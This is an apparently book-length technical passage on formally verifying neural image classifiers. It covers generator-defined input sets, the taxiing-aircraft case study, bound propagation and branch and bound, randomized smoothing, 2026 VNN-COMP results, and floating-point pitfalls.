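Snow on a road sign changes most of the pixels in a photograph, and nobody has a formula for the pixel values that count as snow. Researchers can instead describe such variation with a generator, a program that turns a few numbers into an image. A generator can be a simulator, a formula, or a trained network called a generative model. The numbers may have a plain meaning, such as the position and angle of a camera, or they may form a latent code, which a network learned to use during training and whose meaning people have to work out afterwards.

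### Joining the generator to the classifier

Let g be the generator and z its list of input numbers. The user chooses a set Z of permitted lists, usually by giving each number a range. The images to be covered are then

{g(z) : z in Z}.

Next, the user feeds the generator's output straight into the classifier f. This makes a single network that takes z and returns a class, and the requirement on it is:

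for every z in Z, f(g(z)) = y(z),

where y(z) is the correct class of the image g(z). The verifier treats the joined network like any other and uses Z as the precondition, so it reasons about ranges for a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels. For operating conditions such as "daylight", g takes the place of the camera function c, which has no known formula.

The two-number network from the first section gives a small example. Let g(z) = (0.8 + 0.1z, 0.2 − 0.1z), with z between −1 and 1. Every pair g generates has one high and one low number, so the correct class is always 1. The two numbers differ by 0.6 + 0.2z, so the joined network computes s = 0.1 + 0.2z, which is positive when z is above −0.5. The verifier therefore finds a proof for Z = [−0.4, 1] but finds counterexamples for Z = [−1, 1], including the earlier pair (0.7, 0.3) at z = −1.

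The proof for the smaller range is correct, but the generated pairs form a line segment, which has no area, while the legal set consists of four squares. The network still gets the legal pair (0.7, 0.25) wrong, and no value of z produces that pair.

### A taxiing aircraft

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the method to a network that steers a Cessna along a runway. (Guy Katz, who led the work on ACAS Xu, is a different researcher.) From a camera image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The output is a number rather than a class, but the generator is used in the same way as it would be for a classifier.

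The pictures have only 8 × 16 grey pixels, or 128 inputs, while the originals were in colour and measured 200 × 360 pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) counts this reduction among the simplifications that made verification tractable.

Katz and colleagues trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) on 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, taken with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30° off course. In a cGAN, a generator produces pictures to match a given description, while a discriminator learns to tell them from the training pictures. Each network improves by training against the other. Here the generator's inputs are the state variables p and θ and two latent variables for everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Most verifiers could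 not handle this generator, so the researchers trained a simpler network to reproduce its pictures and connected that network to the controller.

They then divided the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the joined network could produce for any state in the cell and any permitted latent values. They used the equations of motion to convert that range of angles into a range of next states, and recorded every cell that this range touched. By following these links from cell to cell, they could find every state the aircraft might reach. The latent values may change at each step, so the analysis covers sequences in which the centreline dash flickers in and out of view.

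Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards, which probably has no time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Both results hold for the pictures the generator can produce.

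To check how well the generated pictures matched the simulator's, the researchers took each training picture, kept its state fixed and searched for the latent values that gave the closest generated picture. Most matches looked good. In the worst one, near the limit of the state range, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle. The distances were much larger for a rival generator because it drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes.

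The distances are good evidence that one generator is better than the other, but they do not show that the better one is good enough. Katz and colleagues set no maximum acceptable distance. A distance of one could mean that a single pixel changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels changed by 0.09. They mention earlier work on taxiing in which sequences of bounded pixel noise steered the aircraft off the runway, so differences that look minor may matter. The comparison also used the generator's training pictures, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway. It did not measure the difference between X-Plane's images and those from a real camera.

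Katz and colleagues originally let the latent variables range from −1 to 1, but their first verification results revealed strange artefacts in pictures from the edge of that range. They cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square, and report that the match to the training pictures barely worsened. The cut is justified if the discarded pictures were not plausible views of a runway. But it could also hide real failures, so a developer who narrows Z after a failed proof should show people the discarded images.

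Computing power is no longer the obstacle for a network this small. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests whether the joined taxiing network's output stays close to that of a simpler approximation. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60 of the benchmark's problems, and the property held in 59 of them.

### Learning a neighbourhood from pairs of images

The taxiing generator draws whole scenes from a description. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead trained generators that alter a given image, which makes them a replacement for the norm ball. The training data are pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same room under another lamp. The generator takes x and a latent code z, and the neighbourhood of x becomes

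S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The radius ε now limits the latent code instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter call S(x) a learned perturbation set and propose two tests of its quality. One asks whether the set contains a close copy of each real changed image, meaning that

min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of d(g(z, x), x̃)

is small, where d is a measure of distance such as the mean squared difference. The other asks whether latent codes drawn at random tend to produce images like the real ones. They proved that a conditional variational autoencoder, another type of generative model, passes both tests if its training goes well enough, though they add that real networks may not reach the theoretical limits.

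One such model was trained on CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and blur. The closest image in the set differed from the real corrupted image by 0.005 on average, while a random image from the set differed by 0.029. For a collection of about a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions, the figures were 0.006 and 0.049. These errors were measured on test images, so they are better evidence than errors on training images.

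Someone has to look at the images to see what a radius in latent space covers. In the CIFAR-10 model, a radius of 5 includes all the images with motion blur, defocus blur or JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog and snow. Wong and Kolter certified their classifiers with a method that adds random noise to the latent code and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Their most robust classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at a radius of 3.9 and zero at 10.2. A reader who saw only "certified against common corruptions, 39.4%" might wrongly think that the figure covered snow.

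Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used the same kind of generator but joined it to the classifier and ran a verifier, which gives a guarantee with no chance of error. They counted how many of the first 100 correctly classified test images they could certify within 20 minutes each. They write δ for the latent radius.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
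|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Shear slants a digit, like italic type. An uncertified image may only have needed more time to certify, so the steep fall in the shear row does not prove that the classifier fails on slanted digits. We also can't compare the rows directly, because the generator scales δ differently for each image and each kind of change. The same δ = 0.1 may mean a large slant but a faint fog.

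The radii are also small compared with the spread of latent codes assumed in the generator's training. The version of the shear network in Ladner and colleagues' competition has 792 inputs: 784 pixels from the original digit and eight numbers that form the latent code. The model is trained on the assumption that each latent number, once rescaled, follows a standard normal distribution. If so, a random code has less than two chances in a billion of having all eight numbers within 0.1 of the centre, and about one chance in 2,000 of having them all within 0.5. Some of the eight may hardly affect the image, in which case the certified region holds a larger share of the possible slants, but even if only one number mattered, a range of ±0.1 would cover just 8% of them.

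Wu and colleagues also compared ways of training the classifier. Two methods gave almost the same accuracy on generated slanted digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of the images for one and 73.8% for the other. A classifier trained with a model of the slant did best, with 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% of images certified. Part of that gain could come from fitting artifacts in the generated images, so a developer should also test such a classifier on digits that people wrote at a slant.

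The competition's shear problems are now routine. In 2026, six tools settled all 72 of them, and the property held in 64.

### Moving the camera

MetaRoom, another benchmark in the competition, replaces the trained generator with a three-dimensional scan. Its designers recorded rooms as dense clouds of points and can calculate the picture from any camera position by projecting the points onto the image. The classifier has to name the object in view, out of 20 kinds, while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another, by as little as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025°. If the pictures, which are 56 pixels wide, span about 60°, a 0.00025° turn shifts the view by roughly a four-thousandth of a pixel.

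The designers calculated the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement and gave the verifier the resulting box. The box lets each pixel change independently of the others, so it also contains pictures that no camera position could produce, and more of them as the movement grows. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems in 2026, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples, some of which may be pictures the camera could never take.

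A loose camera mount could easily move by more than this. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026), which concerns robots that act on camera images, allows offsets of up to 1 millimetre and 1 degree, which are 100 and 4,000 times as large, respectively. But its guarantee is weaker, because it is probabilistic and relies on offsets drawn at random from the range.

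For flat objects, an exact formula can take the place of the scan. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use the fact that two views of the same plane, such as a road sign or a runway, are related by a 3 × 3 matrix:

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

R is the camera's rotation and t its movement, n and d give the direction and distance of the plane, and K holds the focal length and centre of the image. For any new camera position, the inverse of H maps each pixel of the new picture to the point in the old one that gives its value. Durand and colleagues then put straight-line bounds above and below each pixel's value, extending an earlier method for changes within the picture plane, such as rotations. Because the bounds depend on the camera's movement, they keep some of the link between pixels that MetaRoom's boxes discard.

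Durand and colleagues used this method to find weaknesses to camera movement in several competition networks and in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible. They assume a known lens and a mostly flat scene in which nothing comes to block the view, though the scene need not be flat if the camera only turns on the spot. The method also has to fill any newly visible strip with black or some other guess, because the original picture contains nothing beyond its borders. Within these limits, the method does not depend on how faithful a trained generator is.

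### Real images that the generator leaves out

A trained generator with four inputs can produce at most a four-dimensional set of images in the space of 128-pixel images. A real picture will almost never lie exactly in that set, so the taxiing proof, taken literally, covers hardly any real pictures. The same is true of learned perturbation sets whenever the approximation error is above zero.

One remedy is to add a small norm ball around every generated image:

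{g(z) + e : z in Z, ‖e‖ ≤ r}.

Suppose a proof covers every image within distance r of a generated one. It then also covers any real image that close to a generated image with the same correct answer. Katz and colleagues listed combining generated variation with noise as future work. The noise makes the proof harder because it reintroduces a free variable for every pixel.

The developer also has to justify r, using real images that the generator was not trained on. Suppose the developer fixes r in advance, collects 3,000 independent photographs from the place of use, and finds a generated image within r of each. By the 3/n rule, we can then be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of further photographs from that source lie outside the set. So even with a proof, the claim that the set contains nearly all real images depends on sampling. It fails if the source changes, for instance when snow falls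 on a runway that the developer photographed only in summer.

### Generated images that should not count

A set can also have the opposite fault and include images that have no correct class, or whose correct class differs from the label. Including a meaningless image does less harm than an omission, since the worst outcome is usually a failed proof and wasted effort. Including an image whose correct class differs from the label is more dangerous, because a proof that the classifier assigns the original label then guarantees a mistake, as with the large norm balls on MNIST.

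In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), Riccio and Tonella measured how often five generators produce such images. The generators create test images on which a classifier's answer differs from the expected label. Each made 100 images from MNIST and 100 from a collection of photographed house numbers. All but DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet, also made 20 from ImageNet. The starting label was always "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Two of the 220 participants then judged each image. An image was valid if they could assign it a class from the task, and the researchers left out images on which the two disagreed. In the table, "same" is the percentage of valid images that kept the starting label.

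| Program | What it changes | MNIST: valid / same | House numbers: valid / same | ImageNet: valid / same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Inner layers of a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Curves that outline the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

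Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative models. On MNIST, nearly all their images were valid digits, but little more than half still showed the original 5. The problem was most extreme with Sinvad's images of house numbers. Most looked real, but only about 6 of the 100 were confirmed to be classifier mistakes. In most of the others that people could read, the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

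The programs searched for images that changed the classifier's answer, so these percentages do not estimate the share of bad images in a generator's whole range. But a verifier searches for the same kind of image, so its counterexamples may have similar faults. The ImageNet figures are also very uncertain, because the judges agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 ImageNet images, and 6 of those 10 were valid.

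Checking validity by machine would save a lot of work. Riccio and Tonella tried two validators that learn to reconstruct the training images and reject any input they reconstruct badly. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average. However, both accepted all of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, including incoherent patchworks that people rejected, and both rejected almost all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, most of which people could read. Such a validator measures resemblance to the training data, so it is least reliable on legitimate images that the developers never collected.

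The cGAN benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a network as the judge in a different way. A generator draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and the discriminator estimates the distance from the picture. The property holds if the estimate stays close to the requested distance throughout a small range of distances and latent codes. In 2026 the two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, and the property failed in 12. A failure may mean that the generator drew the car in the wrong place or that the discriminator misjudged the distance in a correct picture. Even a proof leaves some doubt, because two networks trained together could share an error.

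Wu and colleagues therefore want people to examine both the generator's images and the verifier's counterexamples. A badly drawn counterexample is a reason to retrain the generator, while a clear digit reveals a fault in the classifier. If the proof succeeds, there are no counterexamples, so someone has to look for bad images directly, and random samples may not be enough. In Wong and Kolter's lighting model, an attack at the largest radius found latent codes that produced images with dark shadows over the objects, so people should also judge the most misleading images that an attack can find in Z.

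## Proving that every input in a region is classified correctly

A verifier checks whether the region contains an input that the classifier misclassifies. An attack looks for such an input too, but a verifier must also rule out every input it did not try.

### The two-number network by hand

The network from the first section computes s = ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0) − 0.5 and outputs 1 when s is positive. Its legal set consists of four squares, so proving it correct takes four queries. In the square [0, 0.3]², both numbers are low and the correct class is 0, so a proof has to show that s is never positive there.

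The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each quantity in the network from the ranges of the quantities it depends on. Here x0 − x1 and x1 − x0 both lie between −0.3 and 0.3, so each ReLU unit lies between 0 and 0.3, their sum between 0 and 0.6, and s between −0.5 and 0.1. The upper limit of 0.1 does not rule out a positive s, so it does not prove that every input in the region is classified correctly. The limit is too high because the method treats the two units as independent. Their sum could reach 0.6 only if x0 exceeded x1 by 0.3 and x1 exceeded x0 by 0.3 at the same time, which is impossible.

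Splitting the square into two cases removes the problem. If x0 ≥ x1, the second unit is zero and s = x0 − x1 − 0.5, which is at most 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If x0 < x1, the first unit is zero and s is again at most −0.2. So s is negative throughout the square, and the network classifies every input in it as 0. The same proof works for [0.7, 1]², because s depends only on the difference between x0 and x1.

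In the square where x0 is high and x1 is low, [0.7, 1] × [0, 0.3], the correct class is 1. The difference x0 − x1 lies between 0.4 and 1, so the second unit is always zero and s runs from −0.1 to 0.5. This time the lower limit is exact, because s equals −0.1 at (0.7, 0.3), the counterexample from the first section. Splitting the square further therefore cannot produce a proof. The remaining square fails in the same way at (0.3, 0.7).

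The calculation also shows how to repair the network. If the constant is 0.35 instead of 0.5, s is at most −0.05 in the first two squares and at least 0.05 in the other two, so all four proofs succeed. This proves, without a test set, that the repaired network is correct on every legal input. Any constant that is at least 0.3 and less than 0.4 would also work.

### Bounds and branching

Most modern verifiers use the same two steps, bound propagation and branch and bound. To propagate intervals through a layer, the verifier calculates each unit's lowest input by taking the lower limit of every incoming value with a positive weight and the upper limit of every incoming value with a negative weight. This is fast, but it ignores how the units' values depend on one another, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer.

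CROWN, a widely used method, keeps some of those links. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, it encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z can be anywhere between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. By combining these lines backwards through the network, CROWN gets limits on the scores that are linear functions of the original input. In the first square of the two-number example, l = −0.3 and u = 0.3, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.15. For one unit z is x0 − x1, and for the other it is x1 − x0. When we add the two lines, the variable parts cancel and leave 0.3. The limit on s is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is exact and needs no splitting.

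The difference can be very large in deeper networks. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's internal limits with plain intervals on MNIST networks from an earlier competition. This moved the limits on the scores by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units and by up to 792 in one with six such layers.

Straight lines also leave gaps between the limits and the unit's true output. At z = 0 a ReLU unit outputs 0, but the line above it is at 0.15 in the example. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes λ to make the final limits as tight as possible. If the limits are still too loose for a proof, the verifier picks a unit whose input could have either sign and splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign. In each case the unit is exactly linear, so its gap disappears. The verifier calculates new limits, drops every case it can now prove, and splits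 the rest again. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, works on thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Interval arithmetic and CROWN are sound but incomplete, because they sometimes have to answer "unknown". Adding branch and bound makes them complete for ReLU networks in principle, but in practice they may run out of time.

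### How hard the problem can get

Once we know which units are on and which are off, a ReLU network is a linear function, and its worst value lies at a corner of the region. One could therefore verify a network by going through every on/off pattern. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to try this on:

0.24·ReLU(0.33x1 + 0.2x2) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x1 + 1.13x2) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x1 − 1.03x2) + 0.07.

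Bollig lists three of the network's outputs: 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Judging from these, the network seems to calculate the larger of its two inputs, with a small error. When both inputs are between 0 and 10, the first unit is always on and the other two are never both off (except at zero), so there are three possible on/off patterns. The error never exceeds 0.07 in two of them, but in the third, where x2 is less than about 9% of x1, it grows to 0.85 at (10, 0). That strip covers about 4% of the input square, so a few tests could easily miss it.

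With n undecided units, there can be up to 2^n patterns. Each network in the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system has 300 ReLU units, and 2^300 is about 10^90. Branch and bound avoids checking most of these patterns when its limits are good, but no known method always does. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the *Reluplex* paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but every known algorithm for finding them takes exponential time in the worst case.

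The proof uses a network to encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition looks like "x1 or not x2 or x3". With 1 for true and 0 for false, that condition fails only when x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, and the unit ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one such unit per condition counts the failed conditions, and a few extra units can enforce that every input is 0 or 1. Deciding whether the count can be zero is then the same as solving the puzzle, so a verifier that was always fast would solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

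However, worst cases are a poor guide to a typical query. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 such puzzles, each with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles are solvable. In 2026, four verifiers answered all 100 correctly.

Early verifiers were very limited. Goodfellow and Papernot's 2017 post traced the field back to Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who in 2010 verified networks with a single hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units. Xiaowei Huang and colleagues reached ImageNet-sized classifiers in 2016, but they assumed that only some of the units mattered for each input, so their method could miss a counterexample that relied on the others. In 2017 *Reluplex* treated ReLU units exactly, but its queries on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

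### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation needs access to the weights and a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights alone take about 4 GB for one layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs. Randomized smoothing avoids both requirements by giving up certainty. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits the standard form of randomized smoothing to a 2019 paper by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (not the Cohen who worked on rotated runway images).

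The method starts from any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, many times over, and returns the class that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then g gives the same class to every input within an L2 distance of

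R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, explains why this works. When x moves a distance r, the noise blurs the change, and Φ⁻¹ of any class's probability can change by at most r/σ. The leader can fall and the runner-up can rise no faster than that, so they cannot meet before r reaches R.

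Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10: σ = 0.25, 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class, and 10,000 more to find a lower limit on p_A, with a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong. In the worst case, the runner-up takes all the remaining probability, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A radius of 0.25 then requires p_A to be at least 84%. If all 10,000 copies get the same class, the lower limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, which gives R = 0.80, the largest radius these settings can certify for any image, however robust the classifier is.

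An L2 radius of 0.25 lets an attacker change a single colour value by a quarter of its full range. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each can change by only 0.0045, or about 1/255.

The certificate covers only g, so f on its own may still misclassify an input after a tiny change. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which runs the network many times for each answer. Like any proof about a norm ball, the guarantee also assumes that the same label is correct for every input in the ball.

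Researchers disagree about whether a probabilistic certificate is good enough. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a false-positive rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. But the increase seems modest, because when all the copies agree, reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius takes only twice as many samples. The computation needed to certify an image at all is a more serious obstacle. *LipNeXt* puts it at thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network.

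### The 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition is a good guide to what verifiers can do without such sampling. In 2026 its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

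Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279 points and settled 92%. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,814 points. α,β-CROWN had also won every year since 2021, including the smaller 2025 competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

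The image benchmarks were harder than average. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on seven of them:

| Images | Networks | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks | 200 | 63.5% | 16.5% | 20% |
| TinyImageNet | One residual network | 200 | 69.5% | 19% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two vision transformers | 200 | 61.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | Six networks trained for easy proofs | 60 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
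| MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10 | Nine fully connected networks | 180 | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| German road signs | Three networks with two-valued weights | 45 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 18 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200.)

These percentages measure the verifier more than the networks. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. They kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the set, to catch unsound tools. They filtered TinyImageNet similarly. Nobody refuted any of the transformer problems, because that set excludes images on which an attack succeeded.

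The transformers were also tested at a radius of only 1/255, had just two or three layers, and misclassified about 40% of unaltered images. Even so, the winning tool left more than a third of the problems unresolved after 100 seconds each. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and the number of units whose sign is undecided matters more. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

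The competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then tries α-CROWN without any branching. It settled 46% of the problems, mostly by finding counterexamples. It found only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for the winner, and none for the filtered CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images. Much of the progress on hard proofs therefore comes from branching and the tighter limits that go with it.

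The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, although no other tool proved more than 123. It received full points because a claimed proof counts under the rules unless another tool finds a counterexample. But the designers warn that, after their filtering, the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also had ten results judged incorrect elsewhere. Its score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the transformers are robust on all 200 images.

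### Certified accuracy on whole test sets

Measuring how robust a network is requires running the verifier on an unfiltered test set. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the proved share of such a set certified accuracy, and describes it as the main measure in research on certified training, which trains networks in a way that makes proofs easier. For example, the CROWN-IBP method in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* trains on the verifier's worst-case limits and widens the ball from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 rounds.

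Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks. Each network was tested on 10,000 images, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy for each dataset and radius. The "refuted" column is calculated by subtracting the proofs and the timeouts from the correctly classified images.

| Dataset and radius | Correct on unaltered images | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
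|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 9.5% | 4.0% |

Training a network to be easy to verify greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network can classify more than 90% of them correctly, while the one trained for 8/255 manages 57%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network correctly classified 73.7% of CIFAR-10 images under a standard set of attacks at 8/255, about twice the share that a verifier could prove for the network in the table. A network's true robustness is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. For a network trained only against attacks, nobody may be able to tell where its true robustness falls between those limits.

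Ladner and colleagues describe these six networks as state of the art, and the 66.0% at 2/255 is the best CIFAR-10 result for that radius in the sources they cite. At 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods, which use a different network design, the "unquestioned state-of-the-art", so 35.5% is the best result only among ordinary networks.

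A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. Suppose the top class leads every other class by at least m at some input, and each lead can shrink by at most K per unit of distance. Then the predicted class cannot change within a distance of m/K of that input. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network and no sampling. The hard part is training a network that stays accurate under such a limit. *LipNeXt* extends the approach to networks with a billion parameters.

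On full-sized ImageNet, certificates usually come from smoothing and use the L2 norm. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists a 2020 method by Salman and colleagues, which combines smoothing with training on adversarial examples, at 45% certified accuracy for a radius of 1.0 and 28% for 2.0. Methods that first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, do better but take much more computing time. Even a radius of 1.0 is small. An ImageNet picture commonly has 150,528 colour values, and a change of that size spread evenly over all of them would move each by only 0.0026, less than one of the 255 steps between black and white.

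### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

All of these proofs concern a network that calculates with real numbers. A computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after each step. This can break a proof, as the two-number network shows. With a constant of exactly 0.3, the network is correct on every legal pair. At (1, 0.7), s is 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0, so the network correctly outputs 0. But a computer stores 0.7 and 0.3 as binary fractions, and in standard double precision both are slightly too small. The program therefore computes s = 0.00000000000000006, which is positive, and outputs 1.

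With the constant 0.35, s is always at least 0.05 away from zero, so rounding cannot change the answer. Requiring a margin larger than any plausible rounding error is a sensible precaution for a network trained in good faith.

Szász and colleagues show that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the terms as well as on rounding. In double precision with rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 is 1. The result also depends on the precision. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Parallel hardware may add terms in a different order from one run to the next, so a deployed network may give different scores for the same input.

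They proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still give wrong limits on the deployed network's outputs. They also built networks that behave well in real-number arithmetic but behave differently when they detect a certain precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse the real-number network instead of the deployed one.

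This is a serious problem for a buyer who does not trust the supplier, since the supplier could hide such behaviour on purpose. A safety margin does not protect the buyer, because a network can amplify a tiny difference until it changes the answer. For a network that nobody has tampered with, the same effects should matter mainly very close to a boundary between classes. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as a possible way to prove properties of the network that actually runs.

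Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. But a tolerance on the input makes the region larger, and a property that holds in the original region can fail in the larger one. Suppose the constant in the two-number network is 0.3999. In the square where x0 is high and x1 is low, the numbers differ by at least 0.4, so s is at least 0.0001 and the answer is always right. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on each input, the point (0.6999, 0.3001) would count as inside the square, but s is −0.0001 there and the answer is wrong. The judges would then have to accept both one tool's proof of the property and another tool's counterexample.

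Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software and check the output. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because that software also rounds.

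Verifiers can also have bugs. In 2026, the judges counted one of the winner's results as incorrect, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, point out that most benchmarks have no known right answers, so a wrong claim of robustness can go unnoticed. They constructed networks whose robustness follows from simple algebra. In one design, pairs of units receive the same signal t but have constants b and c, with b larger than c. The difference ReLU(t + b) − ReLU(t + c) can never be negative, but a verifier that treats the two units separately may not detect this. These tests revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

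In the long run, the organisers would like to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. The user would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### A comparison with software libraries

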